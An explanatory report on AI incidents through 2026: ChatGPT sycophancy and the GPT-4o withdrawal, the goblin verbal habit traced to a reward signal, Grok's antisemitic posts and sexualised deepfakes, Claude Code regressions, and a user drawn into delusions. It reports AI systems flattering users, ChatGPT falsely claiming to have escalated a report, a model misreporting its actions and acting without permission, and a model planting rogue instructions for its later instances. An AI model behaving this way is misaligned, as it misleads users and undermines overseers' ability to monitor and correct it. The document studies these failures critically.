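OpenAI's reporting has since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, but it reports related tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad responses about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance. In the self-harm test, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, so the share of violations tripled. OpenAI had deliberately made this test difficult. It saw no such increase in live testing, so it released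 the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. The tests are far more relevant than those of April 2025, but the company again had to decide how much weight to give a worrying result when live results looked good.

### Do users want more flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment complicates the idea that users always reward sycophancy. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, apparently because it also gave them useful information. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this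 benefit almost disappeared.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B tests, in which users preferred HH. People may like flattery only up to a point, and the experimental version may have gone past it. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that current models are already close to the level users prefer. The setting may also matter, since a person deciding how to invest has a reason to want good advice, while someone chatting about their day may just want encouragement.

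### Protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and many users protested. Some objected to losing a tool that suited their work or to getting less capable models. Others felt a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users.

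The dispute continued in September, when Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but people who had chosen GPT-4o saw it as another way of taking the model away.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had led to warmer personalities and more creative help in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That 0.1% could still be as many as 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025. The share was presumably higher among those who had access to GPT-4o.

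Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions of the model. The #keep4o movement called the withdrawal a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). An OpenAI employee, by contrast, had posted in November that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon.

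Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. The table shows how often each reason appeared in those posts. One post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
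|---|---:|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that about 13% of 1,482 posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. Some users had spent a long time learning how to get good results from it, and many regarded the choice of model as a matter of principle. Attachment was only one of several objections. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the main classification. The posts also come from a campaign, so they can't show what most users wanted.

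### Distress after updates

An update that improves a model by its developer's standards can still distress users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after that update with those around the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

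These figures measure language and can't be used to diagnose illness. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be heavy users, and some of the negative posts about GPT-5 were probably about its performance. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence to call them true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. But a person can be badly upset without meeting either definition, and the timing of the posts suggests that the updates caused much of the change in mood.

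Users' distress doesn't show that an update was wrong. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls a ban on minors by Character.AI, another companion service, a much-needed intervention, although several users described it as "absolute hell". The paper criticises companies for making such changes abruptly, and notes that no major companion platform has designed a considerate way to end users' relationships with chatbots. OpenAI gave no warning before removing GPT-4o in August 2025, and gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, which the campaigners considered too short.

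The two sides disagree partly about what the fault was. OpenAI counted less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, while many of the protesters valued the relationship that OpenAI regarded as a risk. As a compromise, the company let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Conlon and Schwardmann's results offer some support for this approach. The balance of arguments in the chatbot's advice predicted its effect on people's choices better than flattery did, so a model might be able to sound warm and still tell users what counts against their plans. But Conlon and Schwardmann studied short discussions of set decisions, and people who talk to a chatbot every day for comfort may respond differently to its warmth.

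## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a verbal habit to a reward signal

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, expressions that a model repeats whether or not they fit. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

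The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and were harmless, and OpenAI was not especially worried at the time. The case matters because the diagnosis is unusually well documented. OpenAI traced the habit to one reward signal and published evidence for each step, which it had not done for the flattering update of April 2025. However, the account doesn't include a starting rate, so a 175% rise could mean a few extra mentions per million answers or a few per hundred.

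### Finding the reward

The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the creatures clustered in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which are ready-made system prompts that users can choose to set the chatbot's style. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

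$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that a word popular across the internet would have spread more evenly. But a playful prompt could lead to some mentions of goblins without any fault in training, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The cluster therefore helped OpenAI decide where to look but did not establish what had gone wrong.

OpenAI next examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't, which removes most of the influence of the topic. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

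If the reward were unrelated to the words, it would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't state how many it examined, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the datasets were independent, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 1% of the time. OpenAI chose this reward from among others, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely, but the cluster of mentions had already pointed to the same personality. The percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was in each dataset, or whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or whimsical writing in which they often appear.

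### How the habit spread

A third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose at the same time in both cases, and by nearly the same proportion.

The same parameters produce the answers with and without the prompt, so training can make a word more common in both settings. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds $\delta$ to the score for a rare word, the word's probability grows by a factor of about $e^{\delta}$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "goblin" starts at 1 in 100 with the prompt and 1 in 10,000 without it. Adding 1 to its score in both settings raises the rates to about 2.7 in 100 and 2.7 in 10,000. Both rates grow by the same proportion,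 but users would notice the increase far sooner with the prompt.

Matching growth doesn't rule out a second cause that affected both settings, such as another reward with the same bias. As with the thumbs reward of April 2025, OpenAI doesn't describe a version of the model trained without the suspect reward. It says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

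The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, more of these answers become examples, and the next round of fine-tuning increases the habit further. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and such answers are twice as likely as others to become examples. The fine-tuned model then mentions goblins in about two answers per 1,000. After five such rounds, the rate is about 3%.

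Fine-tuning on these examples also makes the habit independent of the reward, because a model that imitates an answer learns all its wording, including words that were not rewarded. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

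### Four remedies

OpenAI used four remedies, which acted at different points.

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The system prompts available in ChatGPT | The habit in other settings |
| Removing the reward for creature words | The training of later models | Examples that earlier models had already written |
| Filtering creature words from the training data | The training of later models | Tics that nobody had thought to list |
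| Adding an instruction to the Codex prompt | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex | The tendency in GPT-5.5's parameters |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March visibly reduced mentions of "goblin" by GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before answering. If former Nerdy users then got answers like everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. Retiring the personality was quick because it required no training, but people who liked it also lost the parts unrelated to goblins.

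Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, and OpenAI needed both because the habit had spread. Even with the reward gone, a new model would learn the word from unfiltered old examples, and filtering alone would leave a reward that could bring the word back during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't report the effect of each measure separately. A filter that looks only for words would also discard good answers about fairy tales or pigeons, so it helps to check how a model uses each word, as OpenAI did with "frog".

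These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Mentions rose again from GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately. OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about the listed creatures, or any others, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

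The public learned of the problem from this patch, because OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that public attention prompted the explanation. OpenAI also gave users a command to start Codex without the goblin instructions. The command was partly a joke, but it made sense only because the habit was still in the parameters.

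### The delay before a new model

GPT-5.6, the first model in which OpenAI said it had fixed the habit, launched in July 2026, about eight months after the first count in November 2025. OpenAI took roughly half of that time to connect the words to the Nerdy personality. Most of the remaining delay came from the training schedule, because a model already in training had used the old data and the correction had to wait for its successor.

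Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that retraining can be much faster. The Chinese company Xiaomi also moved quickly when its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro kept repeating identical tool calls. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Xiaomi launched the model on 22 September and replaced it on 25 September with a version that repeated itself less. Xiaomi had a stronger reason to hurry than OpenAI, since repeated calls can obstruct the work users ask for. OpenAI could presumably have fine-tuned GPT-5.5 again, but adding a sentence to the prompt took much less work, and an occasional mention of goblins hardly justified a delay.

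If the fault were dangerous, the same overlap would leave a developer with a harder choice between releasing a model it knows to be faulty and holding it back. According to Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI has since cancelled a release planned for October because the model had become worse. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

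There is little evidence on whether later models still mention goblins unprompted. According to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI researcher said that the model would now mention goblins in moderation, when it was cute or appropriate, but the report gives no figures. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence on eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

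ChatGPT has since picked up at least one other habit. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described the chatbot swearing unprompted in a casual chat about a television series. The writer's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had noticed it too. The swearing may have a different kind of cause, but a filter for creature words wouldn't prevent it, and users again drew attention to the change.

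### Behaviour that is harder to count

A program can find every "goblin" in millions of answers, and few of them belong there. Most harmful behaviour has no such marker. Wu and colleagues point out that counts of phrases measure the surface of the language, whereas finding sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. They propose measuring how often a pattern appears without justification. In simplified notation, for $N$ responses this is

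$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i a_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if response $i$ contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_i$ is 1 if a judge finds the use unwarranted and 0 otherwise. Suppose a chatbot praises the user's plan in 30% of its answers before and after an update, but the share of answers with undeserved praise rises from 5% to 15%. Counting praise would show no change, while $U$ would triple.

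Millions of answers are too many for people to judge, so a language model has to do it. Anthropic already uses one to audit sycophancy. Wu and colleagues report that it scored Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5, from 1 to 10, where lower is better, in about 4,000 automated investigations each. The average fell from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5. Such scores can show a change between versions. To trace the cause as OpenAI did, a developer would also have to grade the answers written during training and check which reward favoured the bad ones.

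Even with a good grader, a large rise in a rare behaviour can look small. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is manipulative, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 10.9 answers per 1,000, of which only 0.9 are manipulative. If manipulation then rises by 175%, as the use of "goblin" did, the grader flags about 12.4 per 1,000, a rise of only 14%, which a developer could easily dismiss.

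The diagnosis also depended on OpenAI knowing which personality had produced each response, which let it see that mentions of goblins clustered in one. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful answers clustered among the 2% of simulated users who rewarded them, but a real service has no label for such users. A developer would have to look for clusters by topic, conversation length or signs of distress, and might not try the right one. Some of this information is sensitive, so collecting it would raise privacy problems.

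Deception about actions is easier to investigate in one respect, because a developer can compare what the model told the user with a log of what it did. The developer can then take two attempts at the same task, one reported honestly and one not, and see which scored higher. Failure to ask permission is harder to investigate, because the developer can tell from the log that the model didn't ask, but not whether it should have.

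The comparison would also have to include qualities that nobody suspects. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up. If the effects of rewarding a warm personality spread beyond its setting, as those of the Nerdy reward did, no odd word would reveal it. A developer could detect the problem by grading pairs of training answers for accuracy as well as tone, and checking whether the less accurate answer received the higher reward.

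The goblin investigation began only because one researcher thought a few odd words were worth counting, and outsiders saw the evidence after OpenAI had found the cause. In September 2026, the company adopted a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour sooner, even before it has fully explained or fixed the problem. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model put what amounted to rogue instructions into summaries of its work for a later instance of itself. Other developers can search their own training records for the same behaviour without waiting for OpenAI's diagnosis.

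## Grok and Claude Code: faults outside the model's parameters

A complaint about a chatbot describes its answers without identifying which part of the system caused them. OpenAI eventually traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward signal, and so to the model's parameters. Similar complaints can arise when the parameters haven't changed, because a model's answers also depend on its system prompt and the software around it. This software, often called the harness, controls which earlier messages the model sees, which tools it can use and how much it reasons.

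xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025 on old instructions that an update had brought back. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three changes in the product. Claude Code's fault was one of quality, not values, but finding the cause was harder.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on Musk's social network, X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases, users had not asked for such content. xAI paused the account's replies that evening. Maginative reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content and that Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

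Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok added old instructions that should no longer have been in use. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the fault persisted.

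xAI blamed three passages in the update. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement before its "core values" and to echo hate speech already in the conversation. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot. It then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

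Ablation can miss a cause if either of two lines is enough to produce the fault. Removing them one at a time leaves the fault in place, so each line looks harmless. Testing every combination of 20 lines would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, versions of the prompt, so engineers have to guess which lines to remove together. Two of xAI's three passages had similar effects, since both encouraged Grok to sound like the people it was talking to.

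### The prompt or the model?

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt and not the foundation model, the trained language model underneath the product. Musk at first gave a similar explanation, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and, according to PC Gamer, blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. But on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better.

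The two explanations partly concern different problems. Musk complained that it was hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "MechaHitler", whereas xAI explained a single day's posts. Removing the old instructions could have stopped those posts without giving Grok the politics Musk wanted.

Both explanations could also be true of the same posts. The table gives invented counts of extremist replies per 10,000 for two models, each with and without the old instructions.

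| Model | With old instructions | Without them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 200 | 2 |
| Retrained on better data | 5 | 1 |

Removing the instructions from the original model prevents 99% of the extremist replies, and retraining the model with the instructions left in place prevents 97.5%. Either change would have averted nearly all the harm, so neither the instructions nor the training can be singled out as the real cause. xAI's ablations compared different instructions for the same model, so they could show that the instructions mattered but not whether a better-trained model would have reacted to them the same way.

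Outsiders can check part of xAI's timeline. It ends sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which is 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. PolitiFact found that Grok's account called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" at around that time, and an hour later announced work on removing them. Those statements fit the end of the timeline, but only xAI's records could show when the update started and what it contained.

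Anyone can read the published prompt, and The Decoder found that the revised version still included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok had good evidence for them. But publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the live system uses only that text, and xAI said that code elsewhere had added instructions that didn't belong there. Musk's claim about the foundation model is the hardest to check, because xAI had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

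The problem soon returned in the newly released Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). It could repeat the name without the old instructions or extremist training data because the first incident had put the name on the web. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views when people asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder reports that xAI also intended to change the model itself so that it would stop searching for Musk's views. Until then, the new prompt could only hold the tendency back, much like OpenAI's goblin instruction in Codex.

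### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code reads, writes and runs code for programmers. In March and April 2026, many users said it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's parameters.

| Change | Began | Fixed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less reasoning before acting |
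| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Users can set how much effort Claude puts into reasoning. More reasoning generally improves the result, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. When Anthropic released the Opus 4.6 model in February, it set the default to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In response, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests was much faster and only slightly less capable. Other users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company restored it to high.

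Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by deleting their old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the software instead deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Suppose Claude had left a function's name unchanged because another program relied on it. After the deletion, the conversation would still show that the name was unchanged but not why, and Claude might rename it. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

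Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. A line in the system prompt allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, this line made the model worse at coding. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line immediately.

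### Why internal tests missed the causes

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems.

The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. It appeared only in sessions left idle, so a test that starts a fresh session each time would never trigger it. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the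 faulty code and the related code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic detected the drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. A small drop is also easy to mistake for chance. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks in a test before a change and 67% after it. With $n$ separate tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is

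$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.67\times0.33}{n}}$$

With 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop itself. Making the drop twice the standard error takes about 1,900 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a test that doesn't include the affected kind of work will miss the drop however many tasks it has.

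The lower reasoning effort is a different case, because Anthropic's tests did show a small loss of capability. The company misjudged how much that would matter to users, and a larger test suite would not have shown what users wanted.

### What users' reports added

Anthropic credits people who used the /feedback command and people who posted specific, reproducible examples online with helping it find and fix the problems. An exchange on the forum Hacker News shows why such reports are more useful than ratings. A user gave Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts there as bcherny, the IDs of five sessions submitted as feedback. Cherny said that he had read all five transcripts and that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause.

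The transcripts also suggested another fault. Claude had invented details, such as the version number of a payment service, at steps where it had produced no reasoning, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature from February that lets the model decide how much to reason, and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and reported similar mistakes, but another user said it helped enormously. Anthropic's published explanation doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it is unclear whether adaptive thinking was a fourth fault.

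The most detailed report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. It showed that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Users can't detect such a trend from a single bad session, and they rarely keep enough records to measure one.

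Cherny disputed Laurenzo's estimate that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. He replied that Anthropic had started hiding the reasoning from users to reduce delays, so files stored on a user's computer no longer contained it. Its absence from those files didn't mean that the model had stopped reasoning. This objection doesn't affect the count of code reads, because those are actions, not hidden text.

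The audit shows that the tool's behaviour changed, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Laurenzo dated the shift from late February into early March. The first of Anthropic's three changes began on 4 March and the bug appeared three weeks later, so they can't explain a decline that had already started. Adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, fits the timing better. The work that Laurenzo's team gave Claude might also have changed, although the audit described it as consistent.

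Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. By then, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the harness was at fault, not the models. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just a detailed account weeks later. This is a fair criticism of the correction channel. Anthropic couldn't have named the causes before it found them, but it could have said sooner that it was taking the reports seriously and hadn't ruled out a fault.

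Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the same version as the public. It gives no figures on complaints or code quality after the fixes. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the announced removal. The quoted phrases, such as "short and concise", differ from the 25- and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may well have removed the limits and left other instructions in place. Other users pointed out that Claude Code sometimes hands work to Haiku, a cheaper model, which shows only in detailed logs. When Claude Code runs in an automated process, nobody may be watching closely enough to complain.

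### An announced fix that outsiders tested

Grok's image tool shows why a company's announcement of a fix isn't enough. After xAI added image editing in late December 2025, people used Grok on X to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. On 15 January 2026, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but kept its investigation open.

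The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes tests in which nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

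Grok's public account on X no longer produced the earlier flood of images, so the announced fix had worked where most people could see it, but the separate Grok chatbot still had the fault. The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of further improvement. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the two rounds may not have been equally difficult. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the rounds. The percentages also don't show how often ordinary users succeeded, because the reporters were deliberately testing the limits.

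Regulators have moved more slowly. In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner recommended suspending it until those safeguards were in place, but the companies refused, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. Ofcom tested Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Its case was still open in October, with no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) called it a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. Oregon and Virginia sued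 xAI's owner, SpaceX, in November, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

### What retraining would have changed

Retraining might have made Grok less likely to respond to an instruction to be provocative by praising Hitler. That would have been a useful second safeguard, since another faulty update could add other bad instructions. But retraining would have taken far longer than deleting the old lines from the code, and if left there, those lines could have affected the new model too. Retraining also might not have stopped Grok 4 from picking up the "MechaHitler" meme, because a model that searches the web can find material that wasn't in its training data.

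Retraining would not have fixed any of the three causes of Claude Code's problems. A better model would still have lost its earlier reasoning to the bug and still have run with a lower effort setting and a strict word limit. Anthropic did use training to make Claude less wordy, which could have reduced the need for the limit.

Retraining on the complaints could even have made Claude Code worse. A model that kept losing its reasoning might have earned better reactions by rereading every file at each step. That habit would have stayed in the parameters and wasted time after Anthropic fixed the bug. A company that retrains on users' reactions every few hours, as Cursor does, could train such a workaround into its model before anyone found the bug. Reading transcripts takes longer, but it allowed Cherny to rule out one cause before changing anything.

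Retraining would probably have helped most with Grok's images. If the model itself had refused such requests, it would have done so both on X and in the separate chatbot. A filter covering both could have blocked the requests sooner, and the refusals by rival chatbots show that reliable protection was possible. Neither measure would have removed existing images. In June 2026, five months after X announced its fix, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's own site.

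## A ChatGPT user's attempt to report a month of delusions

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, offered OpenAI the transcripts of a ChatGPT conversation that had drawn him into delusions. The support desk replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. In the Claude Code case, by contrast, a user sent Anthropic the IDs of five sessions and an engineer read all five transcripts.

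With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes both the delusions and Brooks's attempts to report them. Brooks has also sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives only Brooks's side but quotes the transcripts at length.

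### How the delusions grew

In early May 2025, about a week after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He then said current mathematics seemed too flat to describe the world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later named his ideas "chronoarithmics" and told him they could break the encryption that protects payments. It helped him write warnings to security agencies, including the US National Security Agency. When the agencies didn't answer, ChatGPT told him one of them was probably watching him.

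Brooks often had doubts. According to the complaint, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked if he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When he said that his brother suspected mania, it replied that his brother hadn't seen the whole process. By the complaint's count, he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day.

Asking ChatGPT in the same conversation was a poor way to test whether Brooks's discoveries were real, because its answers depended on the earlier text, including weeks of its own praise for them. Brooks finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which had none of that history, and it put the chance that they were real at close to 0%.

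### The report that ChatGPT never sent

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, so that OpenAI could fix the problem for other people. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he questioned this, it told him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

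OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged anything. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found ChatGPT's claims that it could request a review so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left.

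A false confirmation does more damage than a missing report button, because a user who thinks a report has gone through has no reason to send another. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A developer can put the list in the system prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI could also give ChatGPT a tool for filing reports, but that would help only if someone had time to read them.

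### Three rounds with the support desk

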